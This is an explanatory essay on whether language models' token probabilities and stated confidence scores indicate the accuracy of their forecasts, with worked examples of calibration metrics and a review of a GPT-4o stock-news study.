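# Do a language model's token probabilities and stated confidence show how accurate its forecasts are?

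## Forecasts, confidence scores and what makes a score informative

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It can answer questions, summarise documents or write code, and it does so by producing one small piece of text after another. In recent years, researchers in finance and forecasting have also asked these models questions about the future, such as whether a share price will rise after a piece of news, whether a bill will pass or who will win an election. Some of the answers turn out to be wrong, and anyone who wants to act on them would like to know in advance which ones.

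A language model's forecast comes with two possible clues to its accuracy. Before writing each token, or piece of text, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and many providers let users see the highest of these probabilities. The model will also state a confidence figure if the user asks for one. Both clues are easy to get, but it is hard to establish whether they have much to do with accuracy, partly because "confidence" is a name for several different quantities, and partly because a model tested on past events may have read about the outcomes during training.

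### From a prompt to an answer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026), a study of news and share prices, puts a typical vocabulary at between 50,000 and 150,000 tokens. It also distinguishes two components that users normally experience as one, the neural network and the decoding strategy. The network takes the prompt, P, and computes a probability p(s | P) for every token s in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. The decoding strategy then picks a single token from that distribution. The program appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats both steps until the reply is complete.

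Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. Their toy model handles customer complaints and has only four tokens to choose from: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The network gives these tokens raw scores ("logits") of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raw scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

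p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of token i, and T is a setting that engineers call the temperature. At T = 1 the four exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. They sum to about 19.13, and the probability of looking up the order is 12.18 / 19.13, or 0.637. Changing T leaves the raw scores alone but reshapes the distribution:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
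|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in this example the model always looks up the order. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. At T = 1 the model does something else about 36% of the time, and at T = 2 about 55% of the time.

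All the deliberate randomness is in that draw. Given the same weights, prompt and numerical conditions, the network computes the same distribution on every run, although the way commercial servers batch requests can introduce small differences. The draws therefore affect probabilities only from the second token onward, because the network computes those from the prompt and the tokens already drawn. This is one reason researchers who want a probability that doesn't depend on earlier draws ask for an answer that fits into a single token.

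Greedy decoding also discards information. It produces the same reply whether the model gives "look up" a probability of 0.637 or 0.999, so a person who reads only the reply cannot tell how high the probability was.

The temperature setting gives an early hint of a distinction that matters a lot later on. If a question allows only two answers, A and B, the softmax formula reduces to

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B) / T))

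Suppose the gap between the two raw scores is 1 on one question and 2 on another. At T = 1, the probabilities of A are 0.73 and 0.88. At T = 2, they are 0.62 and 0.73. The question with the larger gap gives A the higher probability both times, but the probabilities change considerably. The order of two token probabilities can therefore be meaningful even when their size should not be taken literally.

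### Three numbers from one stock-news question

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, news items about companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. An item might report, for example, that a small manufacturer had announced a large order overnight. The model had to answer A for good or B for bad, followed by a vertical bar and a number between 0 (not confident) and 1 (very confident), as in "A|0.7".

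The first-token probability measures how likely the letter is as the next piece of text. If the network gave A, the answer that shares will rise, a probability of 0.97 and B a probability of 0.03 before decoding (the figures are invented), then A is by far the most probable continuation of the prompt. The network learned to compute such probabilities by predicting the next token in existing writing. Nothing in that training links a probability of 0.97 for A to shares rising 97 times in a hundred.

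The stated confidence is the 0.7, which is also text. The model generated it the same way it generated the letter, by computing a probability distribution and picking from it, and the A was already in its context when it did.

The reply doesn't include a forecast probability. To get one, somebody would have to ask the model a different question, such as how likely this share is to close higher today. The model might write 0.58, an estimate about the share, not about the model's answer.

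For a perfectly coherent forecaster, the three numbers would be equal. If A counts as right exactly when the share rises, then the chance that A is right is the chance that the share rises, and it cannot be 0.97, 0.7 and 0.58 at once. But no mechanism in a language model forces the numbers to agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that token probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, because in a given model either one may be trustworthy when the other is not.

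The terminology doesn't clearly separate forecasts from confidence scores. Stated confidence is also called declared, self-reported or verbalised confidence. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, use "verbalized" for both the probability a model states for an event and the confidence score it gives after answering. Readers who see "verbalised probabilities" in a forecasting paper therefore need to check what question the model was answering.

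### The fair coin

A model can state a probability and, separately, its confidence in that probability. For example, someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen about five thousand heads will put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, and will be very sure of that figure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the fair coin to define aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. No extra context or training data could produce a better forecast than 50%.

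Someone who has picked up an unfamiliar coin will also answer 50%, but because they don't know whether it is fair. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes a person who has flipped a new coin only a few times and can't yet tell whether it favours one side. More flips would settle the question. Statisticians call uncertainty that more evidence can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

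*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of a belief by how far new evidence moves it. An observer who starts with no opinion about a coin and then sees k heads in n tosses should predict heads with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2). One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and twenty heads in forty gives 21/42. Both forecasts are 0.5, so the forecast alone doesn't show how strong the belief is. If the next toss comes up heads, the forecast based on two tosses rises to 3/5, or 0.60, while the one based on forty rises to 22/43, or about 0.51.

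Language models seem to have something like this second quantity, but only inconsistently. Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models evidence from 64 tosses and measured how many new tosses that evidence could withstand. For an ideal observer, the number is 64 however the evidence is written down. For the models, it ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the tosses one by one, and from 9 to 151 when the prompt summarised the same tosses as counts. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When the models first wrote the counts into the context in a reasoning step, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67.

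In the same experiments, a model's token probabilities and its written estimates could differ for the same coin. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the next-token probability of heads followed the listed record with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it exactly. When asked instead for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, the three smallest models gave estimates that followed the record with slopes of at most 0.32. Token probabilities and written estimates could also differ when a model forecasts a share price.

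Dai and colleagues distinguish a forecast from the uncertainty about it by training a small separate model to output a distribution over an event's probability. The distribution's mean is the forecast, and its variance measures the uncertainty about that forecast. For example, Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.20 and 0.07. Each event resolves only once, and both distributions receive the same score for a forecast of 0.6, so outcomes alone can't tell them apart. The researchers therefore also use the spread of human forecasts as a training signal.

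The coin example also shows that a low confidence number is ambiguous. The ideal first-token probability for "heads" on a fair toss is 0.5, but a model with no information should also give 0.5. A stated confidence of 0.5 is defensible if the question is about the call, and 1.0 is defensible if it is about the odds. Sorting right forecasts from wrong ones requires confidence in the call, because someone who understands the coin completely still calls it wrong half the time. A perfect solver of arithmetic problems would always be right with a confidence of 1, but a perfect forecaster would not. One-day share prices are much more like coin tosses than arithmetic, so even a very good confidence score will leave many errors among the forecasts it ranks highest.

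### Ranking, calibration and added information

The claim that a confidence score "carries information" about accuracy can mean that right forecasts get higher scores than wrong ones, that the scores match how often the forecasts come true, or that the score adds information that another variable, such as the model's memory of the event, doesn't already provide. A score can have one of these properties without the others.

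The standard measure of ranking ability is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The definition is friendlier than the name. Pick one right forecast and one wrong forecast at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · Pr(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of the right forecast and s⁻ the score of the wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that wrong forecasts tend to score higher than right ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

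A 0.7 on this statistic in a paper on forecast probabilities is not comparable with a 0.7 in a paper on confidence scores, because researchers compute the two differently. For forecast probabilities, they usually compare events, checking whether those that happened got higher probabilities than those that didn't. For confidence scores, they compare answers, checking whether the right ones got higher scores than the wrong ones.

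Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster gives 0.7 to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

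B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, |B_m| is the number of predictions in that bin, N is the total number of predictions, acc is the fraction of the bin's predictions that came true, and conf is their average confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration. Chen and colleagues mention another test for the two-answer case, regressing the outcome (1 if the stock rose, 0 if it didn't) on the probability. Good calibration would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. They don't pursue this test, because their work relies on the ranking of the scores, not their level.

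The Brier score is the average squared distance between a probability p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It rewards both calibration and distinguishing events that happen from those that don't.

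An example with ten forecasts shows how the three measures can give different results. Score X is 0.99 for five of them, four of which are right, and 0.95 for the other five, three of which are right. With seven right forecasts and three wrong ones, there are 21 pairs of a right forecast with a wrong one. The right forecast has the higher score in 8 pairs, the lower score in 3, and the same score in 10. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right forecast has the higher score, counting each tie as half, so here it is (8 + 5) / 21, or about 0.62.

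X is very poorly calibrated. Its forecasts at 0.99 came true 80% of the time, a gap of 0.19, and its forecasts at 0.95 came true 60% of the time, a gap of 0.35. Each group holds half the forecasts, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.27. The squared errors add up to 2.793, nearly all of it from the three forecasts that were wrong. This gives a Brier score of 0.279, which is worse than the 0.25 X would get by answering 0.5 to everything.

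If a constant score of 0.70 replaces X for all ten forecasts, calibration is perfect and ECE is 0, because seven of the ten are right. The Brier score falls to 0.21. But every pair is now tied, so AUROC is 0.5 and the score doesn't help in deciding which forecasts to trust.

| Score on the same ten forecasts | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (0.99 and 0.95) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.279 |
| Constant 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.210 |
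| X relabelled (0.80 and 0.60) | 0.62 | 0 | 0.200 |

The last row shows why ranking ability is worth having even when the numbers are wrong. Anyone who knows how X has performed can relabel 0.99 as 0.80 and 0.95 as 0.60, and the result beats the constant on every measure that can improve. No relabelling will rescue the constant, because it never distinguished the forecasts in the first place. (With only ten forecasts none of this would be evidence of anything. Had one more of the 0.99 group gone wrong, AUROC would be exactly 0.5.)

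Researchers routinely relabel probabilities this way. One method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that maps old probabilities to new ones. Dai and colleagues applied it to forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Polymarket. ECE dropped from 0.104 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The area under the curve, computed over events, stayed at 0.723 because the S-shaped curve always rises and so keeps the forecasts in the same order.

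*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of a forecaster who is calibrated but uninformed. One of a hundred cardinals in a conclave will be elected Pope, and a forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster has worse calibration, since one in five of the 10% predictions came true and none of the 0.5% predictions did, but these forecasts would be more useful to anyone placing a bet. The informed forecaster also has the better Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the uniform forecast, where lower is better.

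Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on where the analyst draws the bins. If a score gives 0.6 to the group with four right and 0.8 to the group with three right in the same ten forecasts, it ranks the two groups backwards and has an AUROC of 0.38. With two bins, its ECE is 0.2. With a single bin, the average confidence and the success rate are both 0.7, so ECE is 0.

Brier scores aren't comparable across sets of questions, and a score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for toss-ups and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Rare events therefore leave little room to show skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine fifty questions of each kind. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the toss-ups averages 0.125. One with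 no skill on the rare events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups averages about 0.1, which is a better score.

AUROC, ECE and the Brier score each evaluate one score in isolation, so they don't measure whether it adds information to what is already known. If X's five forecasts at 0.99 all concern events that the model read about in training, and the five at 0.95 all concern events that it didn't, a yes-or-no flag for "read about it" has the same AUROC as X, 0.62. Given the flag, X adds nothing, because it doesn't vary within either group. X would add information if the events the model had read about included forecasts at both 0.99 and 0.95, as did the other events, and the 0.99 forecasts did better than the 0.95 forecasts within each set of events.

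### Training cutoff, memorisation and the interaction term

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. Developers usually publish this date, but it is only a rough guide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the date at which the answers suddenly got worse. For GPT-4o that was the end of October 2023, which matches OpenAI's figure. For Meta's Llama 3.3 it was also October 2023, two months before the official date. A model's own answer about its cutoff is less reliable than either the published date or this test. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before xAI's date. A forecasting test is damaged more by the opposite error, when the training data run past the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues got GPT-4o to describe a November 2023 summit by telling it that its cutoff was in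 that month, though they concede that it may have guessed. They advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date.

Memorisation occurs when a model stores outcomes, or text reporting them, from its training data. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, use the example of Kodak, whose shares rose by about 318% in July 2020 the day after it announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Training data from after that month probably include both the announcement and articles about the surge. When a researcher later shows a model the headline and it answers, with a confidence of 1.0, that the news is good, the model may be interpreting the headline sensibly or recalling what happened next. Apparent skill that comes from such recall is lookahead bias, which cannot arise for events after the model's true training cutoff.

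An interaction term is a device from regression, the standard method for estimating how an outcome varies with several other variables. It is the product of two of those variables. In simplified form, the regression that Gao and colleagues run is

return = a + b · forecast + c · memory + d · (forecast × memory)

The forecast is +1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad, and memory is a score between 0 and 1 called Lookahead Propensity. A one-step rise in the forecast is associated with a change of b + d · memory in the next-day return, where b is estimated at 0.141 percentage points and d at 0.162. Moving from neutral to good is therefore associated with a return 0.141 points higher when memory is 0 and 0.303 points higher when memory is 1, so the forecast is more than twice as predictive when the model appears to remember the day in question.

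If a confidence score replaces memory in the regression, d measures whether confident forecasts predict returns more strongly than hesitant ones. When one regression includes both products, each coefficient measures what one variable contributes with the other held fixed. If confidence only reflects memory, its coefficient should shrink towards zero once the memory product is added. The test depends on how well memory is measured, because any memorisation the measure misses can still affect the coefficient on confidence.

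## The first-token probability as a measure of confidence

Chen, Didisheim and Somoza compute the confidence measure in their regression from the probabilities that the network produces before the decoding strategy picks a token. This takes one query per news item and a little arithmetic.

### From log-probabilities to inner confidence

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a company's ticker symbol and the headline and text of a news item, and asked whether the stock's return would be A (positive) or B (negative). They told the model to write only the letter. OpenAI's programming interface (API) can return the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. As *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) explains, a log-probability l corresponds to a probability of e^l. The API returns the probabilities from before the temperature adjustment, so the temperature setting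 doesn't affect them.

Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.478 for A and −1.171 for B. Then p(A) = 0.62 and p(B) = 0.31, and the remaining 0.07 belongs to tokens that the prompt didn't allow. To get back to a choice between two answers, Chen and colleagues divide by the total for the two letters:

p̃(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) = 0.62 / 0.93 = 0.667

Inner confidence is the distance of this normalised probability from one half:

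C = |p̃(A) − 1/2| = 0.167

C runs from 0, when the two letters are equally likely, to 0.5, when one of them has all the probability. The answer here is A because p̃(A) is above one half. If the two figures traded places, the answer would be B and C would still be 0.167. (Gao, Jiang and Yan use the name "inner confidence" for the probability of the chosen answer itself. With two answers that is simply C plus one half, so the order of the forecasts is the same.)

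Normalising can hide the fact that the model gave little probability to either answer. Probabilities of 0.02 for A and 0.01 for B would also give 0.667, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all valid answers and excludes any case where the total is below 0.90. The example above totals 0.93, so it would be kept. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o puts most of its probability on the two letters, but they don't set a minimum.

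Spaces and capitals also complicate the measurement, because "A" and "A" with a space in front are different tokens. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the variants, so that the probability of "red" includes "Red" and both words with a leading space. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), reading the answer letter together with its leading space raised the accuracy of every model tested on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. It also lowered calibration error for most of them, in one case by a factor of about four, and changed which model ranked first.

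*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns that a model may start with a preliminary remark, so the first token may not be the answer. If a reply about a stock begins "Based on the news", the probability of "Based" doesn't measure the model's confidence in its forecast.

### Why entropy gives the same ranking

Chen and colleagues derive C from entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

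H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

When p = 0.667, the entropy is 0.637 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where it is ln 2, or 0.693, and it is 0 when one answer is certain.

The two measures always rank forecasts the same way. Both stay the same if p is replaced by 1 − p, so we only need to consider p ≥ 1/2. In that range, C = p − 1/2, which rises with p. The slope of H is ln((1 − p) / p), which is negative when p is above 1/2, so H falls as p rises. A higher C therefore always means a lower H.

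| Normalised probability of the likelier letter | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.637 |
| 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.325 |
| 0.990 | 0.490 | 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.008 |

The equivalence holds only when there are two possible answers. If the options are "good", "neutral" and "bad", their probabilities could be 0.6, 0.4 and 0, or 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. C for the most likely answer is 0.1 in both cases, but the entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. C can even be misleading, since it is also 0.1 when the most likely answer has a probability of only 0.4. Chen and colleagues say the measure suits questions with two answers, or cases where all the other answers lead to the same decision, such as not buying the stock.

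### Synonyms and longer answers

Entropy over tokens can overstate a network's doubt when different tokens express the same forecast. Suppose the prompt is "The stock market is expected to", and the network gives "rise" a probability of 0.45, "increase" 0.45 and "fall" 0.10. The entropy over these tokens is 0.95. Merging "rise" and "increase", which mean the same thing here, leaves a split of 0.90 to 0.10 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. A researcher can merge synonyms with a dictionary or a clustering algorithm, or avoid the problem by allowing only the letters A and B as answers, as Chen and colleagues did.

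Longer answers can say the same thing in many more ways. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o a thousand times for the most likely cause of an American recession in 2030, in five words or fewer. Among the twenty most probable replies, "Technological disruption and job displacement" had a share of 0.22 and "Technological disruption and job loss" had 0.05. Anyone measuring uncertainty about the economy would want to count these as one answer.

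Longer answers also add randomness, because each token the model draws becomes part of the context for the next. For a prompt P and two tokens S₁ and S₂,

H(S₂ | P) = H(S₂ | S₁, P) + I(S₂; S₁ | P)

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty about the second token once the first is fixed. The second term, called mutual information, is the extra uncertainty that comes from not knowing which first token the model will draw. It is never negative. Chen and colleagues imagine asking a model to forecast the S&P 500 after an interest-rate cut, in a sentence that must end in "positive" or "negative". If the model opens with "While", the sentence is likely to include a reservation, which may change the final word.

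Later tokens, by contrast, look far too certain once the early tokens are fixed. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked to explain Obama and answers "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". "Harry Potter" rightly has a probability near zero, but the probability of "Philosopher" is near one because it follows naturally from "Harry Potter". Averaging token probabilities over the whole answer therefore makes a wrong answer look more certain the longer it is. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) finds more generally that entropy detects errors best at the first wrong token and less well at later positions.

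In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that a model solving mathematics problems can assign a high probability to its final answer even when the working before it is faulty. Averaging over the whole solution gave better-calibrated scores than using the answer tokens alone. So the case for using the first-token probability applies only to short answers with no reasoning before them.

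### Accuracy on 100,000 news items

The main test of inner confidence uses 100,000 items from a Reuters news feed, published between October 2023 and December 2024. Chen and colleagues kept items that were about a single company, were 100 to 5,000 characters long and were time-stamped between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. New York time. They dropped items that closely resembled one from the previous five business days. The sample covers 5,142 tickers and leans towards small firms. About 29% of the items are about companies in the smallest of ten size groups, where the median firm is worth about $100 million.

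The model had no neutral option, so it had to predict a direction even for news that hardly mattered. An answer counted as correct if it matched the sign of the stock's return from the market's opening to its close that day. Chen and colleagues then divided the items into five equal groups by C.

About 51% of the answers in the lowest-scoring fifth were right, and accuracy rose with each fifth to 64.7% in the highest. Averaged over the ten size groups, about 50.5% of the items were associated with a positive return, so always answering A would have been about as accurate as GPT-4o was in its lowest fifth.

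The t-statistic for the difference between the top and bottom fifths (the difference divided by its standard error) is 28.07. Researchers usually take anything above 2 as evidence of a real difference. A value of 28 is almost exactly what the textbook formula gives for two groups of 20,000 independent answers, but these answers aren't independent. A firm with news on a given day had more than one item 31.8% of the time, and those items share a single return. Stocks also tend to rise and fall together. The true t-statistic is therefore probably a good deal lower, but the standard error would have to be fourteen times as large to bring it down to 2, so there is little doubt that the relationship exists.

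It is less clear how much of this is forecasting. For example, a stock might open at $20, reach $23 by noon and close at $22, with a news item published at 1 p.m. The day's return is +10%, so "positive" counts as right even though the price fell after the news. If the item mentions the morning's jump, the model can get the answer from the text without predicting anything, and it may well be very confident when it does. The filters don't remove such items. Chen and colleagues chose the full-day return for simplicity and because time stamps can be wrong, but they acknowledge that using prices from the moment of release would be more precise. In an appendix, they reasonably describe the exercise as "nowcasting". Their trading test avoids this problem by pairing overnight news with the next day's returns, and the high-confidence items did better there too.

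The probabilities behind C are poorly calibrated, so Chen and colleagues rely only on the ranking. When they ran the task with slightly altered prompts, average inner confidence was about 0.48, so the chosen letter had an average probability of about 0.98. But in the main test, even the most confident fifth of answers were right less than two-thirds of the time.

### Which GPT-4o, and what had it read?

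The test starts in October 2023 because Chen and colleagues wanted news from after GPT-4o's training cutoff. They give a dated version for GPT-3.5, "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125", but their technical appendix identifies GPT-4o only as "gpt-4o", an alias that OpenAI can point at different versions. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-4o*, lists dated versions from May, August and November 2024, pairs the alias with the August version, and gives 1 October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff.

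GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff depends on the version. OpenAI later extended the knowledge of the version in its ChatGPT app to June 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with new feature and new GPT-4o model*. Nine of the test's fifteen months would fall before that date. But Chen and colleagues used the API, where OpenAI lists the October 2023 cutoff.

Independent measurements, including the news quiz by Pęzik and colleagues, mostly support that date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, instead asked models to pick the right value of dated American financial facts, such as month-end share prices and inflation figures, from a few candidates. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its level for 2015 to 2020. For GPT-4o that was the first quarter of 2023,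 half a year before the official date. But the estimate is sensitive to the threshold. When they lowered it from a half to a third of the way from chance to the 2015–2020 level, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the date when it stopped claiming to know the answers grew from one quarter to six.

The first month of news, October 2023, may overlap with GPT-4o's training data, because Chen and colleagues left no gap after the stated cutoff, although Paleka and colleagues recommend a few months. This is a flaw in the test, but it is very unlikely to explain the result. If the items were spread evenly over the fifteen months, October would supply about 6,700 of them, and recalling most of those returns with high confidence could lift the top fifth from 51% to 64.7%. But GPT-4o's memory for prices is far too weak for that. In the test by Qian and colleagues, it picked the right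 month-end share price from four candidates only 33% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

### What raises and lowers the score

If inner confidence reflects how hard news is to read, it should be lower for news that investors also find hard to read. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 340,000 overnight news items. They estimated how the odds of a high score vary with what happened to the stock and the market, comparing each firm only with itself at other times.

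Scores were lower for news followed by 30 days of volatile trading, and for news on days of unusually heavy trading in the stock, which may be a sign that investors disagreed. With the median score as the threshold, the coefficients are −0.078 for volatility and −0.106 for volume. For an item with an even chance of an above-median score, one standard deviation more volatility lowers that chance to about 48%, and one standard deviation more volume lowers it to about 47%. Both effects are small, but they are in the direction one would hope for in a measure of confidence. The volatility effect can't be used for prediction because the volatility comes after the news.

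Scores were also lower on days when Reuters published more headlines across all firms. The VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, had no clear effect. Scores tended to be high for lawsuits and low for news conferences, perhaps because a court case more often has an obvious winner.

Chen and colleagues also tried to change the score directly by adding a sentence to the prompt. In one pair of prompts, they told the model that most analysts had the day before agreed, or disagreed, about the firm's prospects. In another, they told it that most analysts agreed, or disagreed, about the consequences of the news. They never indicated which way the analysts leaned. As a placebo, they started a third pair with a string of loosely related words, either "Confidence, clarity, conviction, precision, certainty" or "Doubt, anxiety, mistrust, uncertainty, hesitation".

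| Added text | Mean C, agreement or confident words | Mean C, disagreement or doubtful words | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts on the firm's prospects | 0.480 | 0.476 | 7.25 |
| Analysts on this news item | 0.481 | 0.478 | 7.86 |
| Placebo words | 0.485 | 0.484 | 1.70 |

The comparison is with Bayesian updating, in which a belief ends up more precise if either the starting belief or the new evidence is more precise. For normal distributions, the precisions (one over the variance) add. GPT-4o's scores moved in the expected direction in both analyst conditions and hardly moved in the placebo condition. But the movements were tiny, equivalent to the probability of the chosen letter going from 0.980 to 0.976. The placebo was also a loose match, because a string of nouns differs from a sentence about analysts in more than one way. The model could be responding to "agreed" and "disagreed"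 as words that often appear near firm or hesitant judgements, without doing anything like a Bayesian calculation.

Chen and colleagues also express these averages as percentiles of the scores obtained without any added text, to make the differences look less trivial. These percentiles are hard to accept as they stand, because an average of 0.480 is at the 65th percentile and an average of 0.485 is at the 61st, and a higher score can't have a lower percentile in the same distribution.

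### Why the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1

Most of the normalised probabilities in the news data are close to 0 or 1, so most values of C are just below 0.5. This is partly because the softmax curve flattens as the gap between the two raw scores grows. A probability of 0.990 corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and 0.999 to a gap of 6.9. The gap grows by the same amount as the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.91, so Chen and colleagues can treat the small difference between a C of 0.490 and one of 0.499 as meaningful.

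It also makes the measure fragile. Many providers store a model's weights with fewer digits to save computing power (quantisation), and the rounding can blur these differences.

A likely cause of these large gaps is post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared models before and after this stage on 22,267 factual questions. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264, and wrong answers moved from low probabilities to 0.95 and above. One mechanism, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work, is that the reward models that grade answers during training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. This evidence doesn't come from GPT-4o or from stock news, but it is consistent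 with the gaps found there.

The wording of the question probably contributes as well. When a company announces a large order, "good news" is the right reading of the text, and a probability of 0.98 for that reading is reasonable. Whether the shares will rise is much less certain, but the letter A stands for both answers. Token probabilities also needn't match real-world odds, even when those odds are obvious. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number between 1 and 10, the token "7" had a probability of 81%.

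### Factual questions and forecasts

First-token probabilities do much better on questions of fact. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), Gabriel and Wang tested three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections, PopQA and TriviaQA. The models answered from memory in a few words, and a larger model graded the answers.

Because the answers were names and not letters, Gabriel and Wang couldn't use C. They skipped any spaces, punctuation or opening formula, took the 100 likeliest tokens at the point where the answer proper began, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, and computed

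φ = 1 − H / ln 100

φ is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. The two-way split of 0.667 and 0.333 still scores 0.86. The paper compares φ with the model's stated confidence and with a method that needs more computation, which draws ten further answers and counts how many have the same meaning as the original.

| Questions and model | Share right | AUROC, first token | AUROC, ten-answer agreement | AUROC, stated confidence |
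|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA, Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |

The mean AUROC is 0.820 for the first token, 0.793 for the ten-answer method and 0.700 for stated confidence. The first token's lead over the ten-answer method is statistically significant in only three of the six rows, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches that method with about an eleventh of the computation. They also warn that φ won't detect falsehoods that a model gives a high probability.

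Chen and colleagues don't report an AUROC for stock news, but it can be roughly estimated from their accuracy figures. If accuracy climbs from 51% to 64.7% over five equal groups, the AUROC across those groups is between about 0.54 and 0.57, regardless of the accuracy of the middle three. That is far below 0.820, though ranking within the groups might raise it a little. The models and formulas also differ, but the biggest difference is surely in the questions.

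A trivia question has a settled answer, and a model gets it wrong mainly because it doesn't have the fact. Many names are then about equally plausible, so the first-token distribution is flat and the score reflects the missing fact. In a forecast, a model can interpret a news item perfectly and still be wrong about the share price because of a rumour an hour later or a fall in the whole market, which the first-token distribution can't predict.

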